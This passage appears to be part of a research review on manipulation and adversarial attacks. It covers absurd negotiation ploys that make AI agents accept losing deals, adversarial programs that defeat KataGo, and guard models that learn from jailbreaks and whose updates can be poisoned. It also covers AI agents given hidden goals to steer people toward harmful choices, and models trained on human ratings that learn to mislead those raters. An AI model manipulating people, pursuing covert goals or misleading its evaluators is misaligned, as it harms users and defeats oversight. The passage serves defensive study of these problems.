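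Those results bear on the retry claim. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a 2026 Microsoft Research study by Huang, Payne and colleagues, more directly tested the novelty claim, that AI may find approaches no list describes. AI agents are programs that act for a user, for example by shopping or negotiating. Huang and colleagues suspected that these agents resist familiar forms of manipulation but remain open to tactics nobody would bother to try on a person, because the agents' training data records what works on people, human raters judge what counts as a threat, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine.

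When asked for manipulative negotiating tactics, a language model produced textbook ones, such as opening with an extreme figure, making planned concessions or claiming authority. To get less familiar ones, the team gave the model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles as starting points, on subjects from game theory to Soviet history. Each article yielded roughly twelve strategies, or about 30,000 in total. An article on activation functions, a component of neural networks, led to a buyer who claims that his payment software is mathematically unable to go above $3 per bean. An article on Aboriginal Australians mentions that rising seas once cut groups off from the mainland. From this the model produced a buyer who tells the seller that the waters are rising and offers $5 as a "rescue boat".

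The team tested these strategies in a simple market for coffee beans, where the buyer and seller are both AI agents. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to reach a deal, and either can walk away. Any price between $4 and $8 a bean benefits both. A seller who accepts less than $4 a bean takes a loss, because walking away would have been better. The buyer's $30 can't cover ten beans at $4 each, so a seller who sells all ten always takes a loss.

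When GPT-5 played both sides without any strategies, all 1,000 negotiations ended in deals that benefited both. The team then gave the GPT-5 buyer the generated strategies and had it negotiate with three sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash took a loss in 0.2 percent of interactions, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1 percent. At a 0.5 percent loss rate, the chance of no losses in the first 1,000 negotiations would have been under 1 percent, so the strategies very probably caused GPT-5's losses.

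GPT-5's loss rate of 0.5 percent is low, but a buyer can raise its chance of success by retrying. If the buyer used a new strategy each time and the results were independent, it would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 negotiations with GPT-5, and after four with Qwen3-4B.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the absurdity. Huang and colleagues report that the agents resisted the textbook tactics, sometimes naming the tactic in their reasoning, but they give no loss rate for those tactics. They compare against a buyer that had no strategy, so part of the effect may come from the buyer simply pressing harder for a low price.

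Many of the strategies are also less new than they look. One buyer falsely claims authority by citing a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price at $2 a bean. Another creates false urgency by warning that a climate crisis will soon make the beans worthless. Existing lists of manipulation tactics include both, so only the pretexts are new. The study therefore supports a modest version of the novelty claim. A language model can produce thousands of unfamiliar pretexts, and an agent that resists a tactic in its usual setting may miss it in a strange one.

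The targets were all AI agents, and Huang and colleagues write that a human would dismiss these ploys "in a sentence". They hypothesize that a helpful model with no learned response to a strange premise goes along with it. People can also invent such pretexts without help from AI. Huang and colleagues cite *Wall Street Journal* journalists who got free snacks from an AI running a vending machine by saying the snacks were for a company event.

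### Repairing a superhuman Go program

Experiments on the board game Go show what happened when a defender got a chance to learn from its losses, which the coffee-bean sellers never did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo that didn't learn from the games, and it could look up how KataGo would respond to any position.

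The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired version of KataGo. It exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capturing the ring. The adversary played Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won 95.7 percent of games against KataGo even when KataGo's search was deep enough to make it much stronger than the best human players.

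In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions with such rings to its training. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of fifty games against one new version. After more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against the same version with a deeper search. The adversary needed more computation for each gain in win rate than it had in the original attack, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that training KataGo much more on such positions could make the computation needed to exploit it impractical.

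Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was the continued training of KataGo by its developers. A new ring adversary won 65 percent of games against the version from December 2023. A different adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91 percent, though only when KataGo's search was limited. The developers added examples of both tricks to the training. Another ring adversary then won 56 percent of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

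For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated training between the two sides. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary still won 42 percent of games against the final version, even when KataGo searched very deeply. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 percent when KataGo searched less deeply, after training with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program. With eight times as much search, KataGo lost only 4 percent of games to this adversary, so the training had given it some protection.

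The third repair changed the program's type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. The new program lost 78 percent of its games against a ring adversary.

Most of the successful attacks were variants of a single trick. Human players recognize the variants as the same trick and can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid it. KataGo had only examples to learn from, and what it learned about one shape of ring didn't carry over reliably to others. The Go results are therefore good evidence that repeated attempts defeat a defense built from examples, but weaker evidence that they defeat a person who has understood a description of the trick.

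Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A defender who has seen an attack can therefore catch up quickly, but the attacker needs only one new variant to get ahead again. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still searching for a weakness, much like the active defenses that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues modeled.

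A later experiment on robots had similar results. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents took turns revising attacks and defenses for a humanoid robot. Attacks that stopped the robot when it had no defense still stopped it in 79 of 90 runs with a defense in place. One defense limited how fast the robot's reported progress could change, and a later attack changed its false reports at a rate just below that limit.

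### Learning from a few examples

KataGo learned to resist an attack by playing many games that included the attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a defense could learn from a single example. They studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden. A separate guard model screened every prompt before the main model answered it.

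The team took six known jailbreak strategies and gave the guard one successful example of each. Another language model then wrote about a thousand similar prompts per strategy, and the team retrained the guard on these together with harmless ones. Averaged over three protected models, the attacks' success rate fell by 99.6 percent for new prompts using the same strategies and by 93.6 percent for variants the guard had not been trained on. The guard blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Without the generated prompts, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent with the full set.

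Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler defense that blocked prompts containing certain patterns of text. It worked nearly as well as the guard on known strategies but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants. Of the defenses they tested, this one most resembles a list of literal warning signs.

These are the best results for the learning claim in any of the machine experiments, but the test was easier than the ones that broke the image defenses. Each "unseen" attack was a variant of a strategy the defense had already observed. The team had also prepared the test attacks in advance, so none was designed to get around the updated guard. Peng and colleagues concede that attackers who knew the method might design new strategies against it. They also assume that a developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. They expect the approach to work best when each failure does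 little harm, which isn't true of a scam that takes someone's savings in one payment.

Later systems learn while in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that picks out unfamiliar-looking prompts and trains on them. The guard improved with each wave of new jailbreaks, while guards that received no updates did not. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a commercial system at Sangfor Technologies. Some of the researchers work there, so the figures come from the vendor. Fifteen new threats got past the company's guard between April and June 2026, and the system learned to block fourteen of them. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand.

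Ming and colleagues followed six of the threats through successive updates, each adding training on one threat. The table gives the guard's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the guard misses threats or blocks innocent messages.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
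| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update nearly solved the threat it targeted but helped much less against others. The first five updates raised the guard's score on mathematical disguises by about 11 points, and the sixth, which trained on them, added another 28. The guard generalized well within a technique, scoring between 92 and 97 on academic researchers' published versions of the three disguises. Together with the results of Peng and colleagues, this suggests that learning from observed attacks protects well against close variants of those attacks but only a little against different ones.

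The 16 to 24 hours also leave out the part of the update lag before staff confirm a threat, for which they collect at least thirty examples. That part includes the time the threat goes unnoticed, which is what technology shortens least in the formal models.

In the same study, Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its detector never flagged either kind of misinformation because the messages looked like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard therefore had nothing to learn from. On misinformation about territory, it scored 18.8, slightly below Sangfor's original guard.

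A defense that learns from attacks also gives attackers a way to influence it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that attackers can corrupt the update process in rapid response. In one test, using a model hardened against such interference removed the effect. Ming and colleagues keep a human check at the start of every update partly because of this risk.

### What carries over to human targets

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that nobody has against a person, including unlimited practice in private. The ring adversary trained for the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, against copies of KataGo that kept no memory from one game to the next. The defenders in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues also started afresh each time, whereas people remember earlier attempts.

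The attackers in these experiments also got far more exact feedback than scammers do. An attacker with access to an image classifier can calculate how much each pixel contributes to a mistake. The Go adversary learned the result of every game and could look up KataGo's likely reply to any move. A scammer whose message gets no answer can't tell whether the target was suspicious, busy, or never saw it.

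Finally, every copy of a program has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. The ring adversary won over 95 percent of its games against KataGo, but when Wang and colleagues tried it on two other superhuman programs that it hadn't practiced against, it won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent. People probably differ from one another more than these programs do. However, the other programs shared the underlying weakness. A member of the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then beat one of those programs himself. Similarly, a scam script that works on one person may fail on the next, but a scammer can still exploit a fear they share, such as a grandchild being in danger.

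People may also not make the same mistakes as machines. Amateurs beat the Go adversary, and people aren't fooled by pixel changes they can't see. Carlini and colleagues call the gap between human and machine robustness "astonishingly large". They add that people do seem vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have very little time to look. Scammers also deny their targets time to think, but misreading a picture is very different from misjudging a request for money.

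The testing rule does apply to people. A course that teaches people to spot last year's scams and then tests them on those scams has the same flaw as the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke. The results also apply directly when a machine, such as a scam filter or a shopping agent, stands between the attacker and the person. An attacker may be able to practice on a copy of the filter in private, and the person may trust a message more because the filter let it through.

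AI could also partly replace the copies that attackers lack. Carlini and Wagner's third attacker practiced on a substitute detector and then fooled the real one. A scammer could likewise rehearse on a language model told to behave like an elderly bank customer. This would help only to the extent that the model makes the same mistakes as the customer, and the ring adversary lost most of its effectiveness against a different Go program.

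## Experiments on how AI systems change minds

Warning people about manipulation tactics such as false urgency, flattery or appeals to guilt can only protect them from influence that uses those tactics. Several teams have examined how much AI influence depends on these tactics by having AI systems argue with people or advise them, and comparing what the systems wrote with what the people came to believe.

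### Telling a model to use the tactics

Akbulut and colleagues tested their eight cues in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of dietary supplements. Some then read cards that favored one side, while others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side over at least five exchanges. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

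Both versions of the model had a covert goal. The cue-instructed version was told to pursue it with the manipulative cues. The goal-only version's instructions did not mention cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the cue-instructed version's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 percent of the goal-only version's. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, and they did not differ significantly from each other on any of them.

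This is fairly good evidence that adding cues has little additional effect, especially since the goal-only model was also told not to deceive. It is weaker evidence that cues have no effect, because the goal-only model still used some of them.

Results were less consistent in the other two subjects, finance and health. In finance, among participants who already leaned toward the model's position or had no preference, more strengthened that view after talking to the cue-instructed model than to the goal-only model. But the two models did equally well at winning over opponents and at getting people to stake money. In health, the cue-instructed model won over more opponents than either the goal-only model or the cards, while the goal-only model did worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which were made to look like reviews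 from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing, and that safety training may have made the model dull on medical subjects.

The language model that marked the cues had passed its accuracy checks only on policy conversations, so the team counted cues only in those conversations. It is therefore unclear how much more manipulative the cue-instructed model was in finance and health, the two subjects where its instructions made a difference.

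The team also looked for links between single cues and changes of mind. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement toward the model's position, while maligning outsiders and casting doubt on the person's environment were associated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of combinations they tested, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a model might appeal to guilt only after a participant has started to resist. A defender who took the correlations at face value would stop warning people about appeals to fear, even though fraudsters who made their living from their pitches used such appeals on the police tapes.

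### Detector scores and measured changes in belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) directly compared automatic detectors with changes in belief. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental-health apps help, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Some goals were harmful, such as promoting paid products, and others were meant to benefit the user. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

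The experiment came with a two-stage taxonomy called PUPPET. The first stage determines whether an influence is manipulation, based on how well the speaker hides their aim, whether they exploit a weakness, and whether they tailor the message to the person. The second determines whether the manipulation is wrong, based on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the target is, and whether the target can undo the result. Most of the lists described earlier consist of things a reader can find in a message, but a hidden aim usually can't be found there, because the same advice to buy an app could come from a sincere friend or from the app's seller.

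Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation with prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation and deception, and compared the nine resulting scores with how far each participant's rating had moved. Eight of the nine correlations were practically zero, between −0.05 and 0.04. These included the correlations for whether the model had used any unethical persuasion strategy (−0.023) and for a detector of mental manipulation (−0.022). The ninth score was an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was and wasn't tied to any specific tactic. Its correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

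There are three reasons not to dismiss the detectors entirely. Shen and colleagues stress that they may do well at what they were designed to do, which is recognize a kind of language. GPT-4o did all the scoring, so a stronger model might have found more. The measure of belief change also ignored direction, so a participant put off by a clumsy sales pitch counted the same as one convinced by it.

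The conversations did contain some information about who would change their mind. When the team asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating, the predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The models had an advantage over the detectors, though, because they also saw the participant's starting rating. Someone who starts at 95, for example, can move down much further than up.

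In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result with simulated people. They tested thirteen language models in 1,000 scenarios each, with GPT-4o playing the user. A second copy of GPT-4o scored every conversation for fifteen manipulation strategies and for how well the simulated user resisted. The correlation between the total manipulation score and resistance was about −0.89, so heavier use of the tactics went with much weaker resistance.

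Part of the gap between −0.89 and zero comes from the method. Yue and colleagues correlated 65 averages, each covering 200 conversations, which removes the differences between individual conversations that make human results noisy. The same judge also gave both scores, and a judge that detects a lot of manipulation in a transcript may be more likely to rate the user as having given in. A simulated user may also respond to guilt or false urgency the way written accounts of manipulation say people do. Whatever the causes, a detector validated only on simulated people may be much less useful for protecting real ones.

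### A hidden goal with and without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a list of tactics helps an AI manipulate people. The 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

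One agent was neutral. Another had a hidden goal of steering the participant to a particular harmful option, and instructions to consider the participant's personality and weaknesses. A third had the same goal and instructions, plus a catalogue of manipulation strategies from psychology.

In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the hidden-goal agent, 41.5 percent with the agent that also had the catalogue, and 12.8 percent with the neutral agent. For purchases, the figures were 61.4, 59.6 and 28.3 percent. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat different numbers for purchases, including 35.8 percent for the neutral agent.) The catalogue had some effect on how people rated the options, strengthening the agent's influence on purchases but weakening it on emotional problems.

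Having the catalogue also seems to have made the agent easier to catch. In the purchase situations, 28.9 percent of participants who talked to the agent with the catalogue brought up an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 percent for the hidden-goal agent and none for the neutral one. This is mildly encouraging for defenses built on known tactics, because people seem to notice textbook tactics. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10 percent noticed anything with either the catalogue agent or the hidden-goal agent, and the difference between the two was too small to mean much.

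Even the agent with the catalogue rarely used the tactics that public warnings stress. Urgency appeared in 3.0 percent of its replies about purchases and 0.3 percent of those about emotional problems, and guilt appeared in 2.4 and 5.1 percent, respectively. The agent most often tried to make the participant feel good, a strategy it used in 45.8 percent of its replies about emotional problems.

The experiment suggests that taking the catalogue of tactics away from a manipulator makes little difference, although with so few participants it could have missed a modest benefit from having it. It doesn't show that the listed tactics are useless, because Sabour and colleagues report tactic counts only for the agent that had the catalogue. The hidden-goal agent may have used many of the same tactics without prompting, since descriptions of them are common in the text that language models learn from.

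### Facts, length and speed

If listed tactics add so little, something else must explain why AI systems are persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, looked for that explanation in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two well-known methods, moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic questions and listening), did worse than that plain instruction.

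The researchers also counted the factual claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which fraudsters on the police tapes worked hard at, added only about 0.4 points.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI systems using the fact-heavy instruction against skilled people. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations, participants exchanged text messages with a partner without learning whether it was a person or a machine. The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up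 to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more. The AI systems outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2.

To find out why, the researchers made some of the AI systems write at the debaters' pace. They adjusted message length until the average roughly matched the debaters' and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half. The table compares persuaders with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment, which is why the debaters' gap is larger than the pooled figure of 4.6.

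| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | 0 |

When limited to human length and speed, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Participants also rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

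The coaching was meant to close the gap by making the human debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practice against the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

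World-class debaters had eight hours to study the AI's method but didn't close any of the gap, which suggests that its lead didn't come from a trick people can learn from examples. The debaters seem to have learned what the AI was doing but couldn't type fast enough to do it. An accurate description of the method may not help a defender much, because the description ("it makes a lot of factual claims") is short, obvious and also true of many honest speakers.

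It's less certain that the claims themselves persuade people. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. But slowing the AI also made its messages shorter and gave people more time to think of objections, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. The coached debaters' 54 percent increase amounts to 1.6 claims, which implies that they made between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made about twelve but was no more persuasive than they were.

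### Whether dense argument is manipulation

An AI system that persuades people by telling them many true and relevant things is not manipulating them under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion, so a defense that lets its messages through is working correctly. The results partly support this reading. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81 percent of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

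Other results point the opposite way. In the same study, instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Participants hardly ever detected the false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Even the accurate claims were one-sided, because the AI was assigned a position to argue for.

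The right reading depends on why making many claims persuades people, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle. With more claims, a listener may be more likely to hear the one argument that matters to them, which would be a fairly ordinary way of being convinced. Or listeners may treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Exploiting this mental shortcut would fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation even if every claim were true.

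Either way, the result is a problem for lists of warning signs, because a sign such as "gives many facts and figures" would flag doctors, teachers and honest campaigners as well as manipulators. It would produce even more false alarms than the signs that honest sellers already set off. Fact-checking would catch the false claims but not cherry-picked facts.

Rules that don't depend on recognizing a tactic look more promising, although these experiments test them only indirectly. Slowing the AI and shortening its messages removed about 30 percent of its effect. But such a rule would also weaken honest arguments, and it would leave the AI as persuasive as a coached debating champion. Waiting before deciding may also help. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Five to ten months after the debater experiments, the AI's effect had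 dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither study measured how much of the effect fades overnight, which would be more useful to know for decisions such as whether to transfer money.

### Getting people to act

A scammer needs the target to act, not to change a political opinion, and the evidence on action is more favorable to the lists of known manipulation tactics. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems urge British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

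The second experiment compared eight strategies. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, as in the earlier studies, but it was the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points. Commitment escalation, which leads people from small agreements to larger ones and relies on what Cialdini called consistency, added 20.6. Letting the model choose among all the strategies as the conversation went on worked best, adding 23.7 points.

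Named tactics appear to help get people to act, including one that has been on Cialdini's list for decades, but their contribution was small. The worst strategy produced more than two thirds of the best one's effect, so a person who could recognize and resist commitment escalation would still have faced seven other strategies that worked nearly as well. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the hard part for an AI trying to get people to act may be getting them to talk to it at all.

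In each experiment, how much a strategy changed opinions also did not correlate significantly with how much it increased signing. This may be because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already supported it. A scam victim may resemble these supporters, already wanting a high return or a partner and needing only a push to act.

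In the debater team's last experiment, participants talked with either an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI, using facts about what a donation achieves, increased giving by 21.3 percent of the bonus, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 percent. Facts can therefore move people to act when they concern the action itself. But both experiments asked for little, a signature or a pound, and neither tested what would persuade someone to hand over their savings.

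### Friendly conversation as the attack

Romance-baiting is a fraud that begins with weeks of ordinary friendliness and ends up taking people's savings. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. The scammer makes contact, often with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, then builds trust through daily conversation, and finally steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The team interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent only made contact and built trust, and managers took over when it was time to ask for money.

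To test whether a language model could do the trust-building, the researchers had 22 people exchange messages with two partners for a week. They told participants that both partners were human, but one was a language model set up to text like a person. Participants trusted the model more and complied with 46 percent of its requests, compared with 18 percent of the human operators' requests. The group was small, and complying with these requests is weak evidence that participants would have invested money. Still, each participant dealt with both kinds of partner, so the comparison is stronger than one might expect from so few people.

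The team also ran three widely used content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, on romance-baiting dialogues, and none of the filters flagged any of them. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to the content, since a message that asks about someone's day or sympathizes with a bad one is harmless in itself. An interface that labels manipulation tactics as messages arrive would also have little to label at this stage.

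Most of the FTC's signs are also missing from this stage of the scam. The scammer claims no official identity, presents no sudden problem or prize, and asks for no payment. Those signs appear at the end, when managers press for larger and more urgent investments in cryptocurrency. By then, the victim has spent weeks coming to trust the person who displays them. The victim could recognize the well-documented script earlier, but a wrong-number text from a pleasant stranger is sometimes an innocent mistake.

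The interviews also show scammers guessing who is worth the effort, as Herley's model predicts they must when attacks are expensive. Operators collect the target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and drop anyone who seems too poor or too wary. If an AI model did the scammers' work for almost nothing, they would have less need to screen targets.

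### Optimization as an attacker that keeps trying

In most of these experiments, the AI followed written instructions and didn't learn from its results, but the 2025 study also included a version that did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

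This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o from 2024. Commercial models gained about 0.6 points. Training the open-source models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations didn't produce a significant gain.

The procedure works much like Lowd and Meek's trial-and-error attack on spam filters, except that people's answers are noisy. Tens of thousands of conversations were evidently enough to average out some of that noise. A scammer who did the same would also benefit because the rejected replies never reach anyone who could grow suspicious or report them.

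The optimization favored a fairly ordinary tactic, which was to make more factual claims. The selected replies contained about one extra claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The reward model selected replies only for how well they changed minds, so inaccuracy could increase without anyone choosing it.

Training can have this effect even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Language models commonly learn from people's ratings of their answers, and an answer can earn a good rating by being right or by seeming right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that after such training, people approved more wrong answers, though the models had not become better at the tasks. A method that detected deception planted by researchers did not work on the misleading behavior that came from this training.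 As with the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, success on known examples was weak evidence that the method would work on examples that arose differently.

Training against the listed tactics may also change which ones appear. In 13,000 simulated conversations, Yue and colleagues found no instance of a model flatly denying facts or doubling down on a false statement, but vaguer tactics such as obfuscation were fairly common. They suggest that safety training penalizes the blatant forms and leaves the subtle ones. If they're right, developers who train a model to avoid everything on a list may get a model whose remaining manipulation is harder to spot. The evidence is thin because it rests on one AI judge and on a simulated user who may rarely have given the models a reason to deny anything.

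In these experiments, AI systems changed beliefs and behavior with few or none of the cues described in lists of manipulation tactics, which supports the claim that such lists miss a good deal of AI influence. But none of the experiments found a new psychological mechanism. The systems used means that people have always used on each other, such as evidence, attention and friendliness. They differed in quantity, since no human can produce 294 relevant words in under a second or be patient company to thousands of strangers at once.

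The experiments also weren't well placed to find new kinds of tactics. The reward model could only select from replies that the persuading model had written under a single instruction, and nearly all the instructions came from existing theories of persuasion. In the 2025 study, the number of claims explained less than half of the variation between conditions. The rest could be due to chance, familiar tactics that nobody counted, or something not on any list of known tactics, and counting claims can't show which.

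## Experiments on teaching people the tactics or pointing them out

Defenders can teach people a list of manipulation tactics in advance, or point out the tactics as they come up in a conversation. The strongest result for either approach comes from DISARM, a chat interface that labels manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI agent for advice on everyday topics. The agent had a hidden, harmful goal, such as nudging people who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Participants with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points toward the agent's goal on a 100-point scale of belief. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

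### What DISARM's labels depended on

DISARM users see nothing unusual during the chatbot's first three replies. They then see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which also identifies the pressure in its latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag marks every reply that uses a manipulative tactic. When users click on a tagged reply, DISARM highlights the passage, names the tactic, explains how it may affect them, and states the hidden incentive it may serve.

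Before writing each reply, the agent chose at most one tactic and one incentive from the PUPPET taxonomy, which lists 17 tactics and 5 incentives. The DISARM interface displayed the choice, so it didn't have to detect either one. The attacker and the defense therefore shared one list, and the labels could not miss a tactic that the agent had planned to use. Smith and colleagues designed the experiment this way to measure the effect of the labels separately from the accuracy of a detector. Outside the laboratory, manipulators won't disclose their plans, so the defense will need a detector.

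The team tried to build one and gave up. Two of the researchers independently labeled 100 replies, and a language model labeled them too. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.352 to 0.486 between the two researchers, and from 0.010 to 0.106 between the model and the researchers, which is close to chance. Because two people who know the taxonomy agreed only moderately, part of the difficulty probably lies in the categories, and a better model may not remove it.

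The agent also did not adapt to the labels. It had the same instructions in both groups, including one to back off when the participant resisted. If the labels made people resist more, the agent would have backed off more, making DISARM look more effective than it would be against an agent that responds to resistance by trying a new approach.

It is also unclear how much of the protection came from naming tactics. With DISARM, people also learned that the agent had an agenda and what it was, and no group in the experiment learned only about the agenda. The team also chose topics on which Shen and colleagues had seen especially large changes of belief, so there was a large effect to reduce.

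The labels changed what people thought of the agent more than what they planned to do. Psychologists often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them, and by convention they call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. DISARM lowered ratings of the agent's ethics by 0.85 and people's intention to follow its advice by 0.52. DISARM users showed no resistance in 40.5 percent of their messages, counting those sent before the first notice, and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5 percent.

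### Warnings that name few tactics or none

Other experiments from 2026 suggest that learning about the agenda could account for much of DISARM's effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for one side. The chatbot used the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

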